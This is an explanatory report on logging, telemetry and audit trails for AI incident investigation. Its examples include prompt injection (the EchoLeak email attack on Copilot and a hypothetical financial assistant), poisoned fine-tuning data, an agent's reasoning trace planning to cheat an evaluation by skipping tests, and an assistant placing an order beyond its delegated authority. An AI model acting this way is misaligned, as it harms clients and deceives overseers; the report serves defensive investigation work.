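# Logging and auditability of AI systems, from chips to applications

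## What AI system records are and who uses them

Logging is the automatic recording of events in a computer system. Deployed AI systems produce these records at every level. Chips report how busy they are, servers log when requests arrive, and the software around a model may store the whole conversation. If a system later causes harm or breaks a rule, company investigators, regulators and courts depend on these records because few of them saw the events themselves. An AI system is auditable when authorised outsiders can reconstruct and check what it did.

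Log-keeping is much older than modern AI, but AI systems add two difficulties. First, an investigator can read the rules that a programmer wrote for a conventional program, but a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, has no such rules. It can also act differently when given the same input twice. Second, the records tend to be split between several organisations. The provider develops or supplies an AI system and the deployer uses it, so a bank that rents a model from an AI company for its mortgage chatbot is a deployer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that no single organisation controls the whole life of an LLM, from training to daily use. As a result, often neither the provider nor the deployer can reconstruct an incident alone.

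### One request, layer by layer

Many of the hardest cases involve agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The paper follows a user's request for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet through such a system. In a full deployment, that request involves seven layers, each of which can create a record.

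The user types into an interface, such as a web page or a messaging app, which can record who sent the message, when, and what reply the user saw. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and handles its output. For the weather request, the scaffold joins the user's message to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available weather and spreadsheet tools. It can record that assembled text word for word, along with every step that follows.

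The scaffold sends the text to a model server, the program that runs the model for many users at once. The server can record which model it loaded, how long the request waited, and how fast it produced tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A job scheduler assigns the work to machines in the data centre, and a large model may need several. The scheduler can record which machines ran each job, and the network can record how much data passed between machines.

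Each host machine, the computer that houses the chips, can record its use of processor, memory and disk, and any errors from the software that drives the chips. The accelerator, at the lowest level, is a chip such as a GPU that does the model's heavy arithmetic. It can report how busy it is, how much memory is in use and how long a calculation took. These measurements of work don't include what a request was about. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) rates the numbers inside the model as it computes an answer as the most faithful signal of what the model represents, but reading them takes direct access to the model and special techniques.

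The model first returns a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to carry out an action, here fetching the forecast. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. This loop repeats, with another tool call to write the spreadsheet, until the model signals that the task is complete or the scaffold reaches its step limit. Tools can also leave their own records, sometimes on other people's machines. The weather service can log the query, and the file system records when the spreadsheet changed. When the loop ends, the user receives a reply. Pirch and colleagues note that how much of the intermediate work the user can see depends on the channel and its settings.

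Records from these layers are hard to combine into one account of an event. A model server merges requests from many users into batches within milliseconds, so a single chip reading may cover several people's requests. For *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) built a typical serving system on eight rented machines, each with one Nvidia A100 chip, injected faults and tested 24 automatic diagnosis methods on the resulting data. Methods that combined several kinds of data located the faults best, while those that relied on the paths of single requests largely failed. Each of these groups contained only two methods, and the faults were infrastructure failures rather than harmful answers, so the result gives incident investigators only a hint.

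The same problem arises higher in the stack when several agents share a task. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, so anyone tracing a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. A shared identifier that travels with the request would let them match those logs directly. Deployers who cannot change an application's inner workings can still record its activity from outside. The benchmark in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) records coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code through proxies, which sit between the application and its model or tools, and uses standard software to collect readings from the host and the chips.

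### Logs, telemetry and audit trails

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system makes automatically while it runs. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, add that each entry concerns one event, meaning an observable occurrence in a computing asset. They wrote the guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to replace one from 2006, and NIST's *Log Management* page still lists it as a draft. AI researchers often use the word "log" more loosely. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record that arises from using an AI system, including the task description and the test score. "Transcript" is a narrower term for the full record of one run, with its inputs, tool calls, results and outputs.

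A transcript may also contain the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what a real scaffold keeps. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. Transcripts were the richest source, with each tool call recorded next to its result. The reasoning traces in them were only as complete as the model's provider allowed. For flagship models such as Claude and Gemini, OpenClaw received summaries instead of the full text. With some models, the assistant also hid reasoning and tool details from the user while keeping them on disk. An investigator who reads the transcript may therefore know more than the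 user did at the time, and has to account for this when judging what the user understood or approved.

Telemetry consists of measurements that hardware or software sends out for day-to-day operation. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats much of the industry uses, divides telemetry into metrics (numbers summed or averaged over a period), logs and traces. A trace here is the path of a single request through the services that handled it, not a model's reasoning trace. Each timed step in the path is called a "span". The project recommends linking logs to traces because a log entry alone usually lacks context, such as which part of the program produced it.

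Telemetry is not generally designed to serve as evidence, and its defaults reflect that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still under development, specifies what software should record about each call to a model. The model's name and the number of tokens are standard fields. Input and output messages and system instructions are opt-in because they may contain personal or other sensitive data. The conventions also advise against recording tool descriptions by default, since these can be large. A deployer who accepts the defaults could therefore establish that a model received 100 tokens and returned 180, but would have no record of the text.

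An audit trail is a set of records ordered so that an outsider can reconstruct who or what took each action, when, and under whose authority. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *audit trail* requires the record to be sufficient to reconstruct the events that led to an operation and its result. Ojewale and colleagues also include the decisions people made. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need the version of the model that was live in that channel, the instructions and settings in force, the approvals behind the release, and any emergency fixes with the name of whoever authorised them. All of these records may exist without forming a useful audit trail, because in many organisations they are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

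### Monitoring, auditing and forensics

People who monitor, audit and investigate AI systems use these records at different times and to different standards. Monitoring happens during operation, when engineers watch for slow responses and errors, and safety teams run scanners, programs that search transcripts for signs of trouble, sometimes while the model is still working. Auditing compares a system with a standard, often before deployment, although some researchers call for audits throughout a system's use. AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident.

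The phrase "AI forensics" also has an older meaning, the use of AI by police and other examiners in their own casework. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets that meaning aside and ties the term to findings that can withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. An engineer who suspects a faulty component can replace it and see whether the service recovers. A forensic examiner must also show who held each item of evidence from collection onwards, that nobody altered it, and that others can check the analysis. Logging that suits debugging may not meet these needs. OpenClaw, for example, deletes runtime log files older than 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives a week later cannot use them. The transcripts last longer, but the runtime logs sometimes hold details that the transcripts lack, such as the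 list of tools available to the model during a run.

An investigation can begin even if the AI system did not malfunction. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) criticise an early definition of AI forensics as the study of failures, because it leaves out cases in which an AI system worked exactly as designed and a criminal used it as a tool.

### What investigators want to know

After an incident, an investigator asks what happened, what caused it, who was responsible, and whether anyone breached a duty. These questions require different records, and current methods answer some of them much better than others.

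Reconstructing the events means ordering the agent's actions and comparing them with what the user had asked for, knew and intended. Staeves and colleagues matched the questions that arise in AI cases with the available evidence and judged whether existing forensic methods suffice. They found that existing methods are sufficient to establish which actions an AI system took.

The causes of an incident are harder to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts them into system factors, such as training data and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as a misleading web page; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads or mishandles its task. One incident can involve all three. If an agent leaks private data after reading a hostile page, for example, the page is a contextual factor, but the developer may also have failed to filter the input. Staeves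 and colleagues judge that forensic science still needs new techniques for connecting an action to the input that prompted it, because a model's internal workings are difficult to reconstruct and nobody has quantified the uncertainty in current methods of explaining them. Investigators must also consider that a model working normally, with no attack or defect, may have produced the harmful output.

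People and organisations bear responsibility, and much of the evidence for it lies outside the running system, in approvals, contracts and version histories. Judging whether someone breached a duty requires both facts and a standard, which may be a law such as the EU AI Act, a contract or a company's own policy. To test their catalogue of evidence, Staeves and colleagues examined the US National Transportation Safety Board's public file on the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018. They found 30 kinds of AI-related evidence mentioned in the file's 44 items. More than half of these kinds are policies and procedures, including rules on phone use, fatigue and when to engage the automated driving system. The file also contains sensor measurements and the software's classifications of what lay ahead. The investigators used all this to determine the responsibility of both the developer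 and the safety driver, which sensor data alone could hardly have settled. This is a single case, with a human at the wheel, but it shows that logs can be only part of the evidence an AI investigation needs.

### The case of the financial assistant

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use one hypothetical incident throughout their paper. A regulated financial advisory firm deploys an assistant from an outside provider. The assistant draws on a system prompt, its history with customers, and a retrieval store, which is a searchable collection of documents from which the scaffold copies relevant passages into the model's input. It also has a tool for executing transactions, subject to a set of policy checks. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

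Five causes are plausible:

- Somebody poisoned the fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt a finished model to a particular job, so that the model learned to favour the product.
- An entry in the retrieval store is corrupt, and the model repeats what it finds there.
- A prompt injection reached the model: somebody hid instructions in text that it read in the course of its work.
- The provider updated the model, and the new version behaves differently.
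- The authorisation of the transaction tool is weak, and the checks let through a payment that they should have stopped.

To a client, most of these would look the same. The weeks of bad advice and the single transaction may also have different causes. A fault in the checks, for example, could explain the transaction but not the advice. Three parties investigate. The firm can access its own logs, prompts, retrieval store and records of tool calls, but cannot inspect the model. The provider has the model and its fine-tuning data. The regulator starts with the assistant's reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over.

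## What an application record must contain to explain an incident

The firm's investigators can tell the five possible causes of the financial assistant's failure apart only if their records are sufficient. A record is sufficient for an incident when no two plausible causes would produce the same entries in every field. A saved copy of the chat is not sufficient, because poisoned training data and a corrupt document could both lead the assistant to recommend the fraudulent product in the same words. If the firm also stored the text that the model received, its investigators could look for the corrupt document there.

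Gruber and Hilgert point out that an agent can leave different traces after identical inputs. A single log entry is therefore usually evidence for or against a cause rather than proof of it.

An archive can also document harm thoroughly without showing what caused it. *OOM-RL II* (2026) examines losses in a market account that relied on software AI agents had helped to engineer. The archive established the account's results and showed that the software and its configuration changed during the loss-making period, but it did not establish which configuration produced each action. The paper therefore names no single technical cause and cannot attribute the account's later rebound to any particular repair.

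### Three kinds of cause and the information that bears on them

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and work out what information investigators need for each. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where analysts trace an accident from a crew member's mistake back through supervision to the organisation.

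System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator with a dated copy of the prompt can explain much of such a case. Faults from training are harder to trace. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering in April 2025, the company's best hypothesis was that several changes had caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

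Contextual factors are the wording of the task and the tools and information available to the agent. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. Sometimes the order system refuses the lookup because it has received too many requests, so the agent offers generic advice. If the log doesn't record the refusal, an investigator might blame the model for ignoring the order history.

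Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. A coding assistant that adds payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand subscriptions and so omit recurring charges, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use these categories to label visible flaws, without assuming that a model thinks as people do.

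The information falls into three kinds. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold. System documentation and access cover change logs, settings and, in severe cases, the model itself. Tool information covers each tool's version, permissions, errors and state, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. In the framework, tool information is relevant only to contextual factors, and change logs only to system factors. Investigators have the least information about cognitive errors. The useful parts of the activity log for these errors are the reasoning trace, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. A company that discards reasoning traces to save space loses much of its evidence on these errors.

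Because activity logs often contain personal data, Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted versions in the initial incident report and having developers and deployers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. They also warn that activity logs leave out some facts. If an agent works in a browser, its log consists of screen snapshots, which may not show that the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

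### What the EchoLeak advisories left out

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could make Copilot disclose confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

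The public advisories describe what happened, and Ezell and colleagues could use them to suggest a factor of each kind, but none of the three is precise. Copilot's scaffold evidently failed to filter the malicious email and the outgoing data, but its design is not public. The contextual factor was the attacker's email, but outsiders know little about which other wordings would have worked. The cognitive error may have been that the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's request, or that it identified them as coming from someone else and followed them anyway. A developer could respond to the first error by marking outside text more clearly, but that might do little against the second.

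To choose between these explanations, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They would also need documentation of the defences before and after the patch. Without that documentation, outsiders cannot judge whether Microsoft removed the cause or blocked only this form of the attack.

### What to record, field by field

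The record should hold the exact text the model received after the scaffold finished preparing it. The user's message may be a small part of that text, because the scaffold adds instructions, notes, tool descriptions and retrieved passages. Truncation also removes text that would not fit. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffold did not show it all the error messages. An investigator who had only the terminal's output would conclude that the model had ignored some of the messages, but the stored input would show that it never received them.

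Each passage in the input also needs a label for its source. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested fed trusted and untrusted text into the same input. Without labels, an investigator may be unable to tell a developer's instruction from a line in a stranger's email. The record also needs the time the system read each passage, because somebody may edit a document after the incident. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists twelve requirements for records that support findings about cause. One is that the system store any outside information a tool read and when the tool read it.

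Version fields connect an action to the system that produced it, a connection missing from the archive in *OOM-RL II*. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a record format for coding agents with separate fields for the model that the scaffold requested and the model that answered. In their example, the first field contains a general model name and the second contains a version dated 1 July 2026. A provider can attach a general name to a newer version without any action by the deployer, so the requested name alone may not show that the model was updated. The record also needs the versions of the scaffold and system prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. OpenClaw keeps older copies of its main settings file, and Gruber and Hilgert list these copies among the places where an investigator can find OpenClaw's earlier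 models and permissions.

A reasoning trace can reveal a plan that the actions alone would not. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose trace contained a strategy for cheating an evaluation by skipping tests. The record should state whether it holds the full trace or only a provider's summary. A trace may not be truthful, and *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, treats a model's account of its own reasons as something that needs explaining.

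The record of a tool call needs the parameters and the result as well as the tool's name, because the same payment tool can move ten euros or ten thousand. Kainan and Hershman log the request and the result as two events with a shared identifier, so a call without a result still appears in the log. Ezell and colleagues also want the record to include failed attempts, error codes and the origin of any credentials, which may have come from the user, the developer or an account the agent created.

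Many scaffolds check a tool call against a policy before running it. For every call checked, whether permitted or refused, the record should name the rule, its version, the values compared and the outcome. Kainan and Hershman observe that a session which never loaded a rule can still produce finished work, and nothing in that work shows whether the rule was in force. If the system logs only refusals, an empty log could mean that the agent complied or that the check never ran.

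Delegated authority is harder to record because it passes through several layers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five: the human user, the deployer, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool that carries out the action. In a well-formed system, each layer passes on no more authority than it received. The paper separates this chain of authority from a second chain, which traces where the content came from. An email inbox belongs to both, since the agent needs permission to read it and the messages in it may come from strangers. In EchoLeak, Copilot used the access its user had given it, but the attacker supplied the instruction. An investigator with a record of only one chain could miss this mismatch.

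Existing application records seldom contain enough to explain an incident. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the message or who can retract it. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace each consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards. HANSARD adds that no identity standard in production use traces an authorisation back to the human who began the chain of delegation, so deployers have to build that tracing themselves.

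The record of an approval must contain the approver's name, the time, the decision and a copy of what the approver saw. OpenClaw can hold a high-risk tool call until a person authorises it, which is a natural point to record these details. In practice, systems may not identify the person. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source logging tool for language models, in about 32 person-hours. The team could then trace errors that customers reported, but the records identified the customer's organisation and not the individual who had checked a result. Recording the individual would have required changes to the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

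Finally, the record must show how its entries are connected. Mahale's requirements include an identifier for the whole run and, for each step, its position and the identifier of the step whose output it used. When one agent starts another, Kainan and Hershman allow the new session's log to include a reference to its parent session.

### A sample record

The invented record below covers the financial assistant's unauthorised transaction. Its layout is based on Kainan and Hershman's session log, with added fields for policy, authority and approval.

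| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 2291, step 7; uses the output of step 6 |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:42:17 UTC |
| Model requested / used | advisor-large / advisor-large-2026-08-01 |
| Other versions | System prompt 31; scaffold 4.8.2; temperature 0.2 |
| Input as received | Full text stored, 6,212 tokens; scaffold removed the 14 oldest messages |
| Retrieved passage | Document 417, revision 3, full text stored; last edited 22 September by account "vendor-import" |
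| Reasoning trace | Provider's summary only: client wants lower risk, document 417 rates Product Q as low risk, place order |
| Tool call | Place order: Product Q, €48,000, client account 7731 |
| Tool result | Order accepted |
| Policy decision | Order limit, rule version 12: €48,000 is below €50,000, permitted. Client consent: no check ran |
| Delegated authority | Client 7731 to firm to assistant; scope: read account and give advice |
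| Human approval | None requested |

The last three rows explain how the payment went through. The client had authorised advice, but the assistant placed an order, and the only check that ran compared the amount with a limit. Without those rows, the record would show a correctly executed order from an identified client's account.

The advice remains partly unexplained. Document 417 is a likely cause because somebody changed it in September and its rating appears in the summary of the model's reasoning, but the model might have recommended Product Q without it. The removed messages may also matter, since the client could have ruled out such products in one of them.

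### What OpenTelemetry standardises

Many of these fields now have standard names, so software from different suppliers can describe a model call in the same terms. As of late November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list of attributes includes the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier, the model requested and the model that answered, and settings such as temperature. It also covers system instructions, messages, retrieved documents, tool definitions, and the parameters and results of tool calls.

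The list has no attribute for a policy decision, a chain of delegated authority or a human approval, but deployers can add their own. *Traccia* (2026), a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry, attaches the reviewer's identity, decision and comments to a trace, along with hashes of the input and output. Other organisations' software may not recognise these additions, which is a drawback when an investigation involves several companies.

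The OpenTelemetry conventions give standard names to messages, tool parameters, tool results and retrieved documents, but recording them is opt-in, and software may shorten long messages. For systems in production, the conventions recommend storing the text separately under its own access controls and keeping a reference to it in the trace. A copy of the conventions from April 2026 still listed a common format for these references as future work. The record of a retrieved document need only contain an identifier and a relevance score. If someone has corrected the document since the incident, investigators who look it up may find the harmless version instead of the one the system used.

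OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by late August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry.

### The five causes against the record

A deployer can check a planned record before any incident by identifying which entries would support or rule out each plausible cause. The table shows this check for the financial assistant.

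| Possible cause | Entries that would support it | Entries that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | The model favours the product even when nothing in its input mentions it; the provider's training files contain examples that praise it | The bad advice appears only when a particular passage is in the input |
| Corrupt entry in the retrieval store | The inputs behind the bad advice contain a false passage, and the store's edit history shows when it arrived | Bad advice in conversations whose input did not contain the passage |
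| Prompt injection | The input contains instructions from a source with no authority to give them, and the next steps follow them | Complete, labelled inputs without any such instructions |
| Provider's model update | The model that answered changed shortly before the first bad advice; the provider's change log shows a relevant change | The same version gave sound advice in similar cases, or the bad advice began before the change |
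| Weak authorisation of the transaction tool | The policy check permitted an order outside the delegated scope, or no check ran | A valid check and an approval from someone entitled to give it |

A document identifier is a poor substitute for the text, as the second and third rows show. An attacker can place hidden instructions in the retrieval store, so the record could identify the same document in both cases. Investigators have to read the text to learn whether it contained a false statement about the product or a command addressed to the model.

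With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the firm could see that the model's name had changed and that the transaction tool had run. It would not have the order's parameters, the retrieved passages or the messages. It might detect a model update, but it could hardly tell the other four causes apart.

Even a complete record at the firm would leave the first row unresolved, because the provider holds the fine-tuning data. The firm could show that nothing in the input prompted the model to praise the product, which would suggest that the cause was in the model. But it would need the provider's files to tell poisoned data from an ordinary flaw in training. When records are divided this way, Mahale requires either that one party answer for the whole run or that all parties record a shared identifier and document who holds which part.

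### Failures between people and AI systems

The fields described so far are mostly about the system, and so is the logging guidance that came out of an international scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Auditability is one of the exchange's ten principles for managing AI agents, and it covers an agent's decisions as well as its actions, both while the agent runs and afterwards. Under this principle, agent developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans. They should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs and set up alerts, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent.

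*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that system-level logs miss many serious failures. Such failures can arise when people misunderstand the system's role, hand over a decision without noticing, or supervise it only in name. The paper calls the missing evidence the "interaction-trace gap" and proposes a minimum set of additional fields:

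- transfers of authority between a person and the system
- the role the system was supposed to have, and the role it had in practice
- the points at which a person exercised oversight
- "repair episodes", in which someone notices a misunderstanding and tries to correct it
- "grounding signals", which indicate whether the person and the system share an understanding of the task
- the owner of the final decision

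Its examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A log of inputs and outputs would contain the chatbot's wrong answer, but not show whether the airline meant the chatbot to state its policy with authority or whether the customer had any reason to check the answer elsewhere. The financial firm's records could have a similar gap. If a human adviser approved every recommendation within two seconds, the approval field would be complete even though the adviser could hardly have reviewed anything.

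An invented process and one court case illustrate the argument but do not measure how often such failures occur. Some of the proposed fields are hard to record automatically. A scaffold can log who clicked "approve" and when, but a person has to interpret a conversation to decide what role the system played in it or whether a misunderstanding occurred. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions and private data to developers and auditors who do not need them. It recommends extracting the minimum evidence that a dispute requires.

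### Causes inside the model

Sceptics can object that no record of inputs and outputs will reveal why a model produced a given output, since the cause lies in its internal calculations. There is evidence that causes are hard to find even with detailed logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. They tested automated methods for identifying the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best method found the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

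The result supports the objection less than it seems to, because the methods were scored on their agreement with expert annotations of the failures. If the experts were right, the logs contained enough information to locate the decisive step, and the 2025 methods failed to find it. If experts could reasonably disagree about which step was decisive, the low scores partly reflect an unclear question.

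Mahale shows how such disagreement can arise even when nothing is missing. The paper constructs an artificial run of four steps. The first and third have no effect on the outcome. The second, a retrieval, returns 0 or 1. The fourth, a tool call, copies that value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's value:

y = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

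Mahale applied two rules for finding the cause to 60 such runs. The first, from earlier work, picks the last step that could still change the outcome, and it picked the tool call every time. The second picks the step whose own action made the largest difference, and it picked the retrieval in 52 runs. Both answers are defensible, so an investigator who names a cause has to say whether it is the step where the outcome became fixed or the step that made the largest difference.

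The second rule works only if the log records the random numbers each step used, which ordinary logs omit. To measure a step's influence, an investigator redraws its action many times, reruns the later steps and compares the average outcome with the original one. Suppose the retrieval and the tool call both returned 1, so the outcome was 1. If the later steps use fresh random numbers, redrawing the irrelevant first step lowers the average outcome by 0.5, because the retrieval also changes at random. Redrawing the retrieval lowers it by the same amount, so the two steps look equally important. If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, redrawing the first step doesn't change the average outcome, while redrawing the retrieval still lowers it by 0.5.

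The system must therefore record the source of its randomness while it runs. Mahale notes that this adds no overhead if developers design for it, but that they cannot add the record afterwards. Even with this record, the retrieval scores zero in about one run in ten despite influencing the outcome, because the tool call reverses the retrieved value and the two effects cancel out. Mahale has tested the method only on artificial examples, not on a deployed agent.

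The objection is right about the model's internal workings. A stored input and output can show that the assistant recommended Product Q after reading document 417, and reruns can show whether it would have done so without the document, but neither shows which calculations led from the document to the recommendation. Investigators can still distinguish four of the five possible causes of the recommendation without examining those calculations: a document, an injected instruction, a version change and a faulty check. The fifth is poisoned fine-tuning data, for which the firm's record can at most justify demanding the provider's evidence.

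## What chips and data centres can record

An application can send a model the right text and still get a bad answer because of a fault in the machines that run the model. None of the five suspected causes in the financial assistant's case covers this, and no field in the firm's sample record would reveal it. Engineers use records from chips and data centres to find such faults. Since 2023, researchers have also proposed that outsiders, such as regulators or other governments, use hardware records to check what computation took place without having to trust the operator. This is harder because an inspector has to assume that the company under inspection could alter most of the readings, while engineers can usually trust their own instruments.

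### Records that already exist

All the records in this table exist today, although operators differ in how much they keep.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator counters | How busy a chip was, and its memory use, power and temperature | What the work was for |
| Error logs | Memory faults, or a chip that stopped responding | A chip that correctly carried out wrong instructions |
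| Firmware records | Which version of its built-in control software a chip loaded | What other programs then did |
| Host management controllers | Temperatures, fan speeds and power faults, even after the server's main system has crashed | Which request or model was involved |
| Scheduler and billing records | Which customer or team used which chips, and for how long | Whether the work matched its description |
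| Network flow records | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | The content of the data |
| Power meters | Sustained heavy use of a machine or a whole building | Which program used the power |

Software can collect some chip readings once a second without measurably slowing the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine such readings, which Nvidia chips have offered for several generations. Nvidia's H100 can also count arithmetic operations, instructions and memory accesses, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against an operator who wants to cheat.

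Cloud companies already collect scheduler and billing records to charge customers and detect fraud. But each company has records only of its own customers, and an organisation that owns its chips has no cloud provider to keep such records.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) shows how hard an infrastructure fault can be to find, even for the people who run the machines. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, users began to complain of worse answers, but the company could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three overlapping bugs.

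The first began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to read a million tokens at once. This affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

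On 25 August, Anthropic introduced the second bug by misconfiguring its TPU servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected three models, and Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug affected how servers choose the next token. A model calculates a probability for each possible token, and the server picks one of the more likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program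 that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. With some batch sizes and model configurations, a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens occasionally picked entirely the wrong ones. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It could not reproduce the bug in one of them, Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too.

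Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms differed between platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routing change. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis because they limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore could not examine the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

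Routing records can show which server handled a request, but somebody has to read the answer to know that it was bad. The diagnosis therefore required combining infrastructure records with text that Anthropic had deliberately made hard to access. Anthropic responded by running quality tests continuously on its live systems and promising better tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy. A customer whose assistant gave bad answers that August might have stored every prompt, answer and model name and still had no record that a request had reached the wrong server.

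### Shavit's inspection scheme

Anthropic was investigating itself and had every reason to want accurate records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers a developer who may want to deceive the inspector. The title refers to a language model called Chinchilla, and the aim is to let governments enforce rules on large training runs, including runs by rival governments. Much of the later work on verifying AI computation builds on this scheme, which has six steps:

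1. Governments jointly keep a directory of who owns each high-end AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips.
2. At random moments, the firmware on each chip briefly stops work and copies the model weights in the chip's memory. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a large model's weights are spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds a fragment. The owner stores the snapshot, while the firmware saves its hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The random timing prevents the owner from swapping in innocent weights just before a snapshot.
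3. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of each run, containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. The inspector receives only hashes of it.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering.
5. For every snapshot hash, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to those weights. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so the two sides rerun selected stretches between saved versions and check that the results come close. They do this on a "trusted cluster", an isolated group of chips that both sides trust, so that the inspector never sees the raw data.
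6. Programs on the same cluster check whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too much computation or forbidden data.

To avoid detection, a developer who trained a forbidden model would have to hide every chip used or forge a training transcript. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

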